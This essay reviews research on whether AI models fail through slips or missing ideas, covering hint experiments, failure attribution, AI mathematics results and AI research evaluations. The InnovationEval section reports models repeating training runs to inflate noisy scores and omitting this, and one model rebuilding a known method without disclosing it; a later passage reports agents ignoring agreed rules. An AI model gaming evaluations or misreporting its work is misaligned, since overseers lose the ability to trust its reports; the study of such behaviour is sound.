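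Harder questions tend to get longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent, so differences between questions can't be the whole explanation. This doesn't prove that length causes the inconsistency, because a model may write more when it is already failing to solve the question. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the share of error due to inconsistency for every model except Sonnet 4.

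Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be less consistent, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged.

The study mainly aimed to predict whether advanced AI will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. Its results are harder to apply to slips and missing ideas, because a model that lacks the idea needed to answer a multiple-choice question may guess, and its guesses will vary. Inconsistent errors therefore aren't necessarily slips.

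Random slips can also look like systematic errors. If a model passes a test with probability s, its average squared error on a pass/fail scale is 1 − s. This splits into a bias part of (1 − s)² and a variance part of s(1 − s), so variance's share of the error is s. For the 1,000-step chain that succeeds 4 times in 100,000, almost all of the error would count as bias, even though every failure is a random slip.

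For the software results, Hägele and colleagues scored each unit test as pass or fail, so a higher inconsistent share on longer runs means that the failures were more often on tests the model sometimes passes. The share doesn't show whether the model failed those tests through a slip or by missing an idea.

### Supplying the idea

Giving a model the idea is a more direct test. Sinha and colleagues gave models the whole plan for an easy task, so only execution could fail. Other researchers have given models hints for hard problems, where either planning or execution might fail.

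*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) tested four models on 35 problems from 2026 mathematics olympiads and selection tests. Each model wrote three proofs per problem, using up to 200,000 tokens per proof. In one condition, the model also got a sketch of a correct solution, at most 25 words long. In another, it got a sketch from a different problem, to check whether extra text alone would help. The table gives the share of proofs that passed.

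| Model | No sketch | Sketch for another problem | Correct sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 23% | 12% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39% | 36% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 73% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 39% | 70% |

The correct sketch helped every model, and the wrong one helped none. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the proofs. A panel of International Mathematical Olympiad medallists checked 50 of them and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol's grades on 48. The panel accepted the other two, which the grader had rejected.

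Hasan and colleagues also took 176 runs that had not produced an acceptable proof after 600,000 tokens and let each continue for another 200,000. Of these, 15 succeeded without help and 77 succeeded with a sketch. Three of the models did about as well with a late sketch as with one at the start of a fresh run. Muse Spark succeeded in only 17 of its 71 runs with a late sketch, compared with 34 when it had the sketch from the start, so its earlier attempts probably hindered it.

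Models differ in how many tokens they need to finish a proof after receiving a sketch. On a larger set of 57 problems, GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 proofs within 200,000 tokens of receiving the sketch and 168 within 1.6 million. Opus 4.8 completed 113 within the smaller limit and 153 within the larger one. Much of Opus's difficulty was therefore in completing the proof once it had a strategy.

To combine the two stages, Hasan and colleagues divided a run into blocks of 200,000 tokens. Suppose that a model without a strategy has a chance α of finding one in each block, and that ε(j) is its chance of finishing the proof within j blocks, counting the block in which it found the strategy. The chance of a proof within K blocks is then

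α ε(K) + α(1 − α) ε(K − 1) + … + α(1 − α)^(K−1) ε(1)

Each term covers one block in which the strategy might first appear. If the model always finishes the proof in the block where the strategy first appears, so that every ε is 1, eight separate one-block runs give the same chance of a proof as one run of eight blocks. If it needs more time, the long run is better. With α at 10%, and a model that finishes in the same block half the time and in the next one otherwise, eight short runs give a 34% chance of a proof and one long run gives 55%.

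The researchers estimated α and ε from short runs and from runs with sketches, then predicted how many proofs the models would complete in longer runs without help. For Opus, the typical error was 2.9 proofs out of 171, compared with 7.2 for a simpler method that used only the success rate of short runs. For GPT-5.5, the simpler method did slightly better, as expected when execution takes so little time.

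### Ideas compared with plans

Hasan and colleagues' sketches often contain a plan as well as an idea. One sketch, for a Romanian problem about a sequence of whole numbers, gives a divisibility relation to derive, a quantity to track for each prime, and the contradiction to aim for. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Primitive*, tried to test ideas without plans. They took 182 mathematics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and wrote down the main observation behind each solution, leaving out the calculations. Supplying this observation raised the accuracy of all 12 models by 18 to 30 percentage points.

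They also asked GPT-5.4 to write an idea and a step-by-step plan for each problem without seeing the solution. The table shows how three models did with these and other kinds of help.

| Help supplied | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 nano | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 45% | 53% |
| The model's own statement of the idea | 49% | 46% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4's plan | 60% | 54% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4's idea | 64% | 61% | 65% |
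| Idea taken from the solution | 72% | 69% | 79% |

GPT-5.4's ideas helped more than its plans, so breaking the problem into steps does not explain the whole gain. Ideas taken from the solution helped most, partly because GPT-5.4's own ideas were sometimes wrong. Asking a model to state an idea before starting helped little, and it made Qwen3.6-27B considerably worse.

In a separate test, Xing and colleagues asked each model to state the idea for a problem without solving it. Across all 12 models, 83.6% of the failures without help were on problems where the model could not state the idea. They concluded that finding the idea is the main bottleneck.

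That figure probably overstates the role of missing ideas. Qwen3.6-27B solved 53% of problems but correctly stated the idea for only 25%. When it solved a problem whose idea it had not stated, it had usually found the idea partway through its reasoning. The total also comes mostly from weaker models. GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, had correctly stated the idea for 75% of the problems it failed. For 53% of them, it had stated the idea and could also solve the problem when given the idea. Some of those failures may have been slips that a second attempt would have avoided.

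The grading may have favoured GPT-5.4, which drafted the reference ideas and also judged the models' answers. But three people with graduate training in mathematics reviewed the reference ideas, and human annotators agreed with 95.5% of its 200 sampled judgements.

A hint that doesn't help is difficult to interpret. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports that a strategy helps only if the model can carry it out, so a good human idea may be of little use to a model that lacks the required technique. A hint can also help by saving routine steps. For example, the colouring argument would help a program that had run out of time searching the chessboard, even though a longer search would have succeeded without it.

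### Restarting from just before an error

If a slip ruined a run, the agent should often succeed when it goes back to the step before the slip and tries again. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) describes a test of this with EvoCUA-32B, a model that operates a computer through its screen. A language model looked for the step where each failed run first went wrong. Restarting from just before that step used retries much more efficiently than restarting the whole task. This suggests that the earlier steps were sound, provided the language model had found the right step.

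Rerunning part of a task can produce a success by luck, so an experiment that corrects a step also needs reruns without the correction. *MASIF* (2026) reports such a comparison for systems of several agents. The researchers restored failed runs to a suspected error, either replaced that step with a correction by Gemini 3.1 Pro or left it unchanged, and let the agents continue. Correcting the step rescued substantially more runs than leaving it unchanged in four of seven set-ups. In another, which used mathematics word problems, 42.1% of the failed runs succeeded with the suspected error left in place, so that step had not made failure inevitable in those runs. Correcting it brought no clear further benefit.

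A similar comparison can measure recovery from errors. In *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026), a teacher model used to train another model makes several attempts to continue from an error and several more from just before it. The error counts as recoverable if at least half of the attempts from the error succeed. It counts as irreversible but avoidable if at most a quarter of those attempts succeed and at least half of the attempts from just before it do. All other cases are ambiguous. A failure caused by a missing idea would usually be ambiguous, because going back a step doesn't supply the idea.

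### Finding the step that ruined a run

Other researchers read the transcripts of failed runs and try to identify the decisive mistake. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines this as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Applying the definition requires judging what would have happened without that error.

For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three experts divided the transcripts among themselves and marked the labels they were unsure about. They discussed these labels until everyone agreed. A wrong label that an expert felt confident about could therefore go unreviewed.

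Three people independently labelled every transcript for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026). On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement on the decisive step was 0.91 for τ²-Bench, a test of agents that use tools, and 0.67 for a set of longer runs with more code. The 0.67 overstates their agreement, because it covers only the 86 runs on which at least two of the three agreed.

Language models don't agree much more readily. *ReCast* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to label 1,496 failed runs. All three models agreed on 51% of the runs, and two of the three agreed on another 23%. People had to settle the remaining 26%.

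Even if TRAJDEBUG's annotators agreed perfectly, their labels would not be a fair count of slips and missing ideas. They could mark a step only if it contained an explicit mistake, such as contradicting an earlier observation or misusing a tool's result. An agent that lacks an idea may make no such mistake. It may try one sensible approach after another until it runs out of time, which leaves the annotators no step to mark.

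*AgenTracer* (2025) describes a way to check labels by experiment. An AI analyser corrects steps in a failed run to find the one that decided the outcome. The researchers also put errors into successful runs at known points. They can use these errors to test whether a method finds a known fault, but not to measure how often agents fail because they lack an idea. A correction to a real failure can also contain an idea that the agent would never have had.

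Researchers could tell a slip from a missing idea or gap in knowledge by rerunning the agent many times from just before the failed step, without a correction. If it often gets the step right, the original failure was probably a slip. If it never does, but succeeds once someone supplies the step, it probably lacked an idea or some knowledge. This works only where researchers can restore the earlier state exactly, which is easy for a proof or a program but often impossible once an agent has sent an email or spent money.

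## Mathematics, where finding the idea and carrying it out can be separated

Mathematicians can sometimes take just an afternoon to check a result that their field spent decades failing to find. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, and the model Claude Fable 5 refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. It says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how much the map stretches space near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere. Alpöge's post giving a counterexample was 216 characters long, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. Checking the counterexample takes routine algebra, so nearly all the difficulty lay in finding it.

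Formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was the opposite kind of task for AI systems. The main ideas were already in print, because Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s. Anthropic had a team of AI agents formalize the proof, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. The agents followed Wiles's argument closely, but still needed almost two weeks and about six billion output tokens.

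### FrontierMath's three ratings

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard problems written by mathematicians. Each answer is a single exact number or similar object, so a program can check it. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which includes a history of the benchmark by one of its contributors, reports that models scored 2% at launch in late 2024. Models soon did much better, and in May 2025 Epoch AI flew thirty mathematicians to Berkeley to work on a harder level, Tier 4.

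FrontierMath's problem writers estimate how much background knowledge, creative insight and execution time each problem requires, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. The background rating runs from 1, for school mathematics, to 5, for research level. Creativity is the number of hours an expert would need to find the key ideas, and execution is the number of hours the expert would then need to work out the answer, including any programming. METR's human completion time would combine these two figures into one.

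These ratings could show directly whether models fail for lack of ideas, but Epoch AI does not appear to have published such an analysis. It has published results by tier. In an analysis of earlier models, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, it counted 57% of problems as solved and judged about 20% to be out of reach. Models had solved more of the lower tiers, but the higher tiers probably demand more of all three things.

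The ratings are also estimates by people who already know the solution, although Epoch AI has other mathematicians review them. Some of the problems were faulty. A second review of 35 problems found two wrong reference answers, six cases of missing assumptions and two problems that were too easy to guess. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a revised version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), after correcting 12 Tier 4 problems and removing seven. Before the revision, a model could fail a problem because the answer key was wrong, and the failure would have looked as if the model had missed the idea.

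There are now almost no failures on Tier 4 left to explain. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 in September and solved the last problem there that no AI system had solved before. Epoch AI has also built a benchmark of unsolved problems, described in *About FrontierMath* (2026). Its editorial board of mathematicians helps grade the problems by how significant a solution would be.

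The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy drew a similar distinction between long tasks and hard ones when he commented on the original FrontierMath benchmark. The Decoder's *AI benchmark FrontierMath exposes the relativity of measuring artificial intelligence* quotes him as writing that models could solve complex closed problems but struggled with long sequences of work that a person would find very easy. He wanted new tests for "all the 'easy' stuff that is secretly hard". The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem have since completed a very long sequence of work, though in a setting where a computer can check each step.

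School olympiads have a similar history. In 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both missed the sixth, which was to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025×2025 grid while leaving exactly one square bare in every row and column. An arrangement that uses the fact that 2025 is 45 squared takes 2,112 tiles, while the more obvious one, which leaves the diagonal bare, takes 4,048. By 2026, most of GPT-5.5's proofs passed on the newer olympiad and selection-test problems that Hasan and colleagues set, even when the model wasn't given a sketch of the solution.

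### Does a machine's cost grow faster than a person's?

At a workshop in September 2025, Fields medalist Timothy Gowers suggested that a model could solve many hard problems and still be a much less efficient searcher than a good mathematician. He pictured both people and machines as searching for a proof, with the machine trying possibilities faster but the mathematician dismissing more of them without trying them. He hypothesized that the machine's expected search time grows much faster than the mathematician's as proofs get longer.

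Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, turn this into a formula. Suppose that a proof is a string of N symbols from an alphabet of size A. A blind search has about A^N strings to try. Someone who can rule out most of them searches as if the proof were shorter, with a length of only pN, and tries about A^(pN). If there are ten symbols and the proof has 20, a person with a p of 0.2 tries 10,000 strings and a machine with a p of 0.3 tries a million. If the proof has 40 symbols, the person tries 100 million and the machine a trillion. The machine had 100 times as many strings to try for the shorter proof and has 10,000 times as many for the longer one. In general,

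t_machine = a × t_human^b

where b is the machine's p divided by the person's. The constant a is small if the machine does each operation quickly. If b is above 1, as Gowers's hypothesis implies, a fast machine wins on easy problems and eventually loses on hard ones.

Holmes and Schmitt tested the formula on Project Euler, a website whose problems need both a mathematical idea and a program to calculate a numerical answer. Their data cover 3,840 AI attempts at 50 problems by 26 model configurations. Each configuration is a model with a particular reasoning setting and sometimes extra software around it. They excluded one configuration, which had attempted only problems that other models had failed.

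Human time for each problem is the geometric mean of the five fastest solution times, measured from when the site published the problem. Slower solvers are left out because they may have started late. Machine time is the total number of tokens a model generated on a problem, in both failed and successful attempts, divided by its number of successes. This measure includes a model's failed attempts, whereas METR's human times leave out the hours of people who never succeed. Including failed attempts makes a considerable difference, since the typical one used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the typical successful attempt.

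The exponent b was below 1 for 20 of the 25 configurations. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.64, so when a problem took people ten times as long, the model used only about 4.4 times as many tokens. The five configurations with exponents above 1 all used software that made the model retry or break a problem into parts, and most of those estimates were very uncertain. Taken at face value, the overall result is the opposite of what Gowers expected.

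However, Holmes and Schmitt fitted each model's curve only to problems that the model solved in at least half of its attempts. The average number of tokens a model uses per success is its average per attempt divided by its success rate, so for these problems it is at most twice the average per attempt. A problem that a model solves once in 20 attempts takes 20 times the average per attempt, but the filter removes it. The filter removed only three of GPT-5.4's 50 problems, but 22 of the 28 that Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted.

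Holmes and Schmitt therefore repeated the analysis with other cut-offs for the three strongest models. The table gives b.

| Lowest success rate included | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.55 |

The exponent stays below 1, but it rises for every model as harder problems are added to the fit. Problems that a model never solved can't be included at any cut-off, because the calculation would divide by zero successes. Those are the problems on which a model is most likely to lack the idea. So the study is good evidence that models search efficiently on problems they can usually solve, but it provides little evidence about the ones they can't.

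Even on the solvable problems, a low b does not necessarily mean good mathematical judgement. Holmes and Schmitt give the example of a problem that takes a person 30 minutes of thinking and two hours of programming, and a model 45 minutes of thinking and 15 minutes of programming. The model finishes first, though it is slower at the part that needs an idea. If thinking scales as Gowers suspected, the model's faster programming would pull b below 1 only when harder problems involve a larger share of programming, which seems plausible for Project Euler.

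Models also tend to check easy answers more than they need to. Suppose two problems require 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, and the second takes people ten times as long as the first, so b is 1. If the model adds 5,000 tokens of needless checking to each, the totals are 6,000 and 15,000, and b drops to 0.4.

### An exponential curve without a long chain

Holmes and Schmitt also tested whether success falls exponentially with human time, as it would with a constant hazard rate. They divided each model's problems into six groups by human time and averaged the success rate within each group. The exponential curve fitted these averages well, with a median R² of 0.92 (1 is a perfect fit) across the 22 configurations with enough problems. For GPT-5.4, R² was 0.99, and the success rate halved with every additional 4.1 hours of human time.

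The averaging improves the fit because it hides differences between the problems in a group. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, Holmes and Schmitt also had to drop any group with no successes, which removed some of the hardest problems.

Project Euler is a poor match for the theory behind the curve. A constant hazard suggests a long chain of steps, any of which can go wrong, but Holmes and Schmitt point out that a Project Euler problem typically depends on one mathematical simplification, with little left to do afterwards. The curve still fits, which is another reason not to treat an exponential decline as a sign that small slips are accumulating. Holmes and Schmitt conclude that reliability limits the models more than search efficiency does, but an unreliable model here may be one that often fails to find the simplification.

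The estimate also depends heavily on which solvers' times are used as the human time. GPT-5.4's 50% time horizon is 2.7 hours using the single fastest solver, 4.3 hours using the five fastest, and 107 hours using the fastest fifty. Late starters inflate the last figure, but some of the spread is presumably because some people saw the idea early and others did not.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

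In June, Holmes and Schmitt wrote that AI had not yet visibly accelerated research mathematics. One of their explanations was that models have learned many mathematical tools but may be poor at building new ones. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 groups of problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean.

The computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. A unique game has many variables, each with the same set of possible values, and constraints that each link two variables. Choosing a value for one variable leaves exactly one permitted value for the other. If all the constraints can hold at once, the game is easy, because the solver can guess one value and follow the constraints from there. If 1% of them have to fail, following one of those can make all the later values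 wrong. Khot conjectured that, with enough possible values, it is NP-hard even to tell a game in which 99% of the constraints can hold from one in which at most 1% can. He conjectured the same for any two percentages, however close to 100% and 0% they are. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls the conjecture an iconic question in the study of how hard problems are to solve.

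Proofs in this area usually start from a problem known to be hard and turn it into a game. They replace each value with a long codeword and check supposed codewords with a simple test. The test must nearly always accept genuine codewords and reject fakes, which is difficult to arrange when each answer has to determine the other exactly.

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of 38 of the 372 groups, identifies the key idea as a "latent alphabet gadget". The gadget has a large set of hidden symbols and a nonlinear rule for reading a visible value from them. Small random changes to the hidden symbols rarely alter the value that an honest reader gets, but any sufficiently rich family of linear functions detects them. With the gadget in place, the proof can use a theorem from earlier work unchanged.

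Xie's survey grades the gadget as new, meaning a literature search found no precedent. AI systems did the initial readings behind the survey's grades, which Xie calls provisional. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, came to a similar view from reading the paper. In messages published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she described a "completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and a crazy recursive construction. She also found the paper nearly impossible to read without AI help. The paper cited earlier work without explaining why that work could apply despite known impossibility results. She still thinks there may be a proof based on a more natural code.

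Human experts were getting close by another route. Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students had proved a weaker statement related to the conjecture, in which one value can be compatible with up to four others. 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), a Chinese account of the race, reports that they wrote up 95 pages in three days after hearing rumours of OpenAI's proof in September. Their proof also depended on a new error-correcting code and drew on Minzer's seven years of work on related questions.

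*On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) explains that weaker result in the order a reader might discover it. The paper starts with the earlier construction, shows where it falls short, and goes through preliminary attempts at a repair before giving one that works. No comparable account of OpenAI's proof is public. OpenAI released abridged reasoning traces for some of its results, but these may leave out the failed attempts, which would show how many ideas the model tried.

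The day after publishing the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of sign errors and patched 14 others. Sign errors are among the most routine mistakes in mathematics, and a proof with a very original idea can still contain one.

### A five-page counterexample

On 2 December, Anthropic published a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, listing its model Claude as the author. The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules for transforming vectors that respect addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. On a complex space with finitely many dimensions (more than one), every operator has an invariant subspace besides the zero vector and the whole space, because it maps some line into itself. The question was whether the same holds for every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space such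 as ℓ², the space of infinite sequences whose squared sizes have a finite sum. In this setting, the subspaces must be closed, meaning they contain all their limits.

Mathematicians had known since the 1980s that the answer is no in some more general spaces. Many had tried to prove that the answer is yes for Hilbert spaces. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced such a proof in 2013 and withdrew it after a gap was found. Per Enflo, who had found one of the earlier counterexamples, posted another supposed proof in 2023.

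Claude's construction starts with finite blocks and joins copies of them into larger and larger ones. The final operator is the limit of this process. The proof that it has no invariant subspace is by contradiction. If it had one, there would be a non-zero vector x inside the subspace and a non-zero vector y at right angles to all of it. Applying the operator to x any number of times and adding up the results in any combination would always give a vector inside the subspace, and therefore at right angles to y. But the paper gives a combination that is not at right angles to y.

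The block structure came from OpenAI's October release, which included an operator with no *hyperinvariant* subspace. A hyperinvariant subspace is one that is mapped into itself by the operator and by every other operator that commutes with it. (Two operators commute if the order in which they act makes no difference.) Ruling out hyperinvariant subspaces is easier than ruling out all invariant subspaces, because there are fewer of them. OpenAI's construction keeps the blocks apart with projections that commute with the operator, and such a projection always produces an ordinary invariant subspace. If P is the projection and T the operator, then T(Pv) = P(Tv), so T maps P's range into itself. The projections that made the construction work therefore prevented it from solving the full problem.

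Claude's idea was to link the copies with small perturbations instead. The perturbations must be large enough to destroy the subspaces inside each block but small enough for the process to converge. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, likewise describes the use of blocks as borrowed and the way of connecting them as new.

More is public about this search than about the one behind the Unique Games proof. According to 网易's *Anthropic宣称攻克希尔伯特空间“不变子空间问题”，近百年数学悬案迎来AI反例？* (2026), an internal version of Claude was already working on the problem when it read Xie's survey on 5 November, and it had the proof nine days later. Anthropic's researchers then confirmed the argument and helped improve the write-up. We would learn more about the search from how long Claude had been trying before 5 November, and how many other approaches it had abandoned, than from the nine days.

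Specialists found this proof much easier to understand. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki praised the short block construction and predicted that it would soon be a textbook exercise. Within days Cătălin Badea had written a step-by-step explanation, which is mentioned in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). For that audit, Go Check Yourself also ran the Lean version of the proof through three separate programs and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces and closed subspaces, as the problem requires.

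The episode resembles the experiments in which Hasan and colleagues gave models a sketch of the solution, except that Claude's hint was a solution to a different problem. Claude had to recognise that the construction was useful and find the one feature that had to change. A human mathematician who did the same would get credit both for the insight and for knowing the relevant paper.

### Insight, or fast search with wide knowledge

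On one reading of these results, AI systems can now complete some very hard steps that need insight. Two models found constructions that experts had missed for decades, and how they found them matters little, since people also try many bad ideas before a good one. McCarthy preferred to judge creativity by the solution alone, which would support this view, particularly for the strange new code in the Unique Games proof.

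The other reading is that the models replace insight with speed and unusually broad knowledge of the literature. OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture is the best example. The conjecture proposed an upper limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof takes its main ingredients from algebraic number theory, a distant field. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the tools were already known and that only their use here seemed new. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model "just executed like an amazing mathematician". Xie found the same pattern many times in the October release. For example, the proof about Thompson's group F, a much-studied object in algebra, applies a 1983 theorem about maps with no approximate fixed points. The survey found no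 new foundational theory on the scale of the largest human ones.

Some of the problems may also have needed less insight than their age suggests. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had probably made little progress on unit distances because they believed the conjecture was true. Several people who worked on invariant subspaces also seem to have been trying to prove the wrong answer. A model that is as likely to try disproving a conjecture as proving it has an advantage on such problems that has little to do with ingenuity.

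Persistence seems to matter as well. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks, after being prompted not to give up. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, though it improved a related bound. In November, Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis that he had obtained with AI, so the August failure did not mean the idea was out of reach.

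I think the second reading explains most of the unit distance result and part of the invariant subspace result, but it does not easily explain the new code. The code was not in the literature, so wide knowledge could not have supplied it. Fast search could have found it, but there are so many possible codes that the model must have had some way of choosing which to try.

Better evidence can come from varying the amount of computing, as OpenAI did when it measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem. If a model guesses independently, its success rate should rise with computing as the formula for repeated attempts predicts. If it usually finds the construction within a small budget, it is choosing its ideas well. If one long run does much better than many short ones with the same total budget, the model is either building on its earlier attempts or needs the extra time to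 finish the proof. Hints can distinguish these two explanations, as they did for Hasan and colleagues.

Anthropic could also rerun its model on the invariant subspace problem many times, with and without Xie's survey. If the model finds the coupled blocks only after reading about OpenAI's version, the survey supplied a large part of the idea. The same test would work for the Unique Games proof with a model trained only on older papers. It would also help to have a list of the problems that each company's models failed to solve, because hundreds of solved problems is a much higher success rate if the models attempted 500 than if they attempted 50,000.

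FrontierMath's ratings could test Gowers's hypothesis more fairly than Project Euler did. Epoch AI could compare the tokens a model uses per correct answer with the creativity hours and the execution hours separately. This would still work now that models solve nearly every problem, because token use varies even where the success rate doesn't. If token use scaled with creativity hours with an exponent above 1, and with execution hours with an exponent below 1, that would mean quick programming had been hiding a weakness in finding ideas.

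The two readings also lead to different expectations outside mathematics. A system that succeeds by trying many ideas needs a quick way to find out which ones are wrong, such as Lean or a short calculation. Its advantage should shrink where testing an idea takes weeks, while a system that is good at choosing ideas should keep more of its advantage.

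## AI systems on open-ended research

Testing an idea in machine learning can mean training a model for many hours, and the score varies between identical runs. But in mathematics, a computer can often check a finished proof quickly and with near certainty. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers, who expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Several studies from 2026 separate engineering from coming up with ideas well enough to test that expectation.

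### Reinventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can invent something that people have already invented but the model has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its early results. The hidden invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip) and no internet access. Each had to think of a new technique, program it, run experiments and keep going until it succeeded or gave up.

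Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure drops to 15% if we compare scores after similar training times and count only the part of the method that the task's rules allowed. Even that seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5 achieved 2% of SDPO's gain, according to the full report of the same name (Owen, 2026).

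Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless technique more chances to score well by luck. If a technique's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Judging by their transcripts, both models knew that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5's stated aim was "to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's omitted them. Repeated attempts help when success can be checked reliably, as with unit tests for code, but when the score is noisy they also produce false successes.

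Epoch AI unintentionally tested execution in two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Both had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and showed signs of remembering its details, so they did not need to invent anything. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but did not disclose this. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO, then dropped it after several discouraging experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but none of the three models matched the original result.

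Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks. Fable 5.1's failure doesn't fit either description very well. It had the right idea but gave up on it because the early results were bad. Its version of the idea may have contained an error, or the experiments may have been too noisy to trust. In either case, it needed to judge whether the idea deserved more work.

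Epoch AI has tested only one invention so far, SDPO. The comparison is biased in favour of people, since SDPO was published because it worked. Nobody has measured how many human teams would match it given 3,000 GPU-hours and no hint about where to look.

### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a looser task, with no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and asked researchers who had written them to review the agents' answers as they would any other submission. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table have shifted away from the data a prediction model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own running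 costs, separate credits for experiments and full access to the web.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about likely failures expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

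The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen objected that the agent that wrote the tables paper had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no such signal could work. Both reviewers criticised the use of artificial or hand-picked data and writing so dense that it obscured the agents' findings.

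Both reviewers said that the agents' first ideas resembled the reviewers' own early approaches, but the agents dropped these ideas after experiments too small to be conclusive. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches, discarded all of them within 14 hours, and used much of the remaining time to write a paper arguing that the task was impossible. Each agent began with its most ambitious idea and, because it gave up too easily, was left with its weakest.

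Good criticism didn't fix the agents' papers. AI reviewers raised many of the problems that human reviewers later raised, and the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators disagree about whether to call this a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a failure to let go of an early view. Some of the mistakes do look like effects of the task's length. For example, the agents acknowledged rules about page limits and exploration time early on but later ignored them, perhaps because they lost track of them when their software condensed the earlier text. But the papers also drew conclusions that didn't follow from their evidence, and remembering the page limit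 would not have fixed that.

The study is very small, with two pilot runs, two main runs and one repeat of the question about tables that used GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Codex software. Sol made many of the same mistakes, although it worked with real shifted data and spent its budget differently, using all of it in just over two days. Before the runs, the collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. If that estimate was correct and the outcomes were independent, both papers would fail 49% of the time. Two rejections are therefore weak evidence about the success rate, and the logs and reviewers' reasons are more informative.

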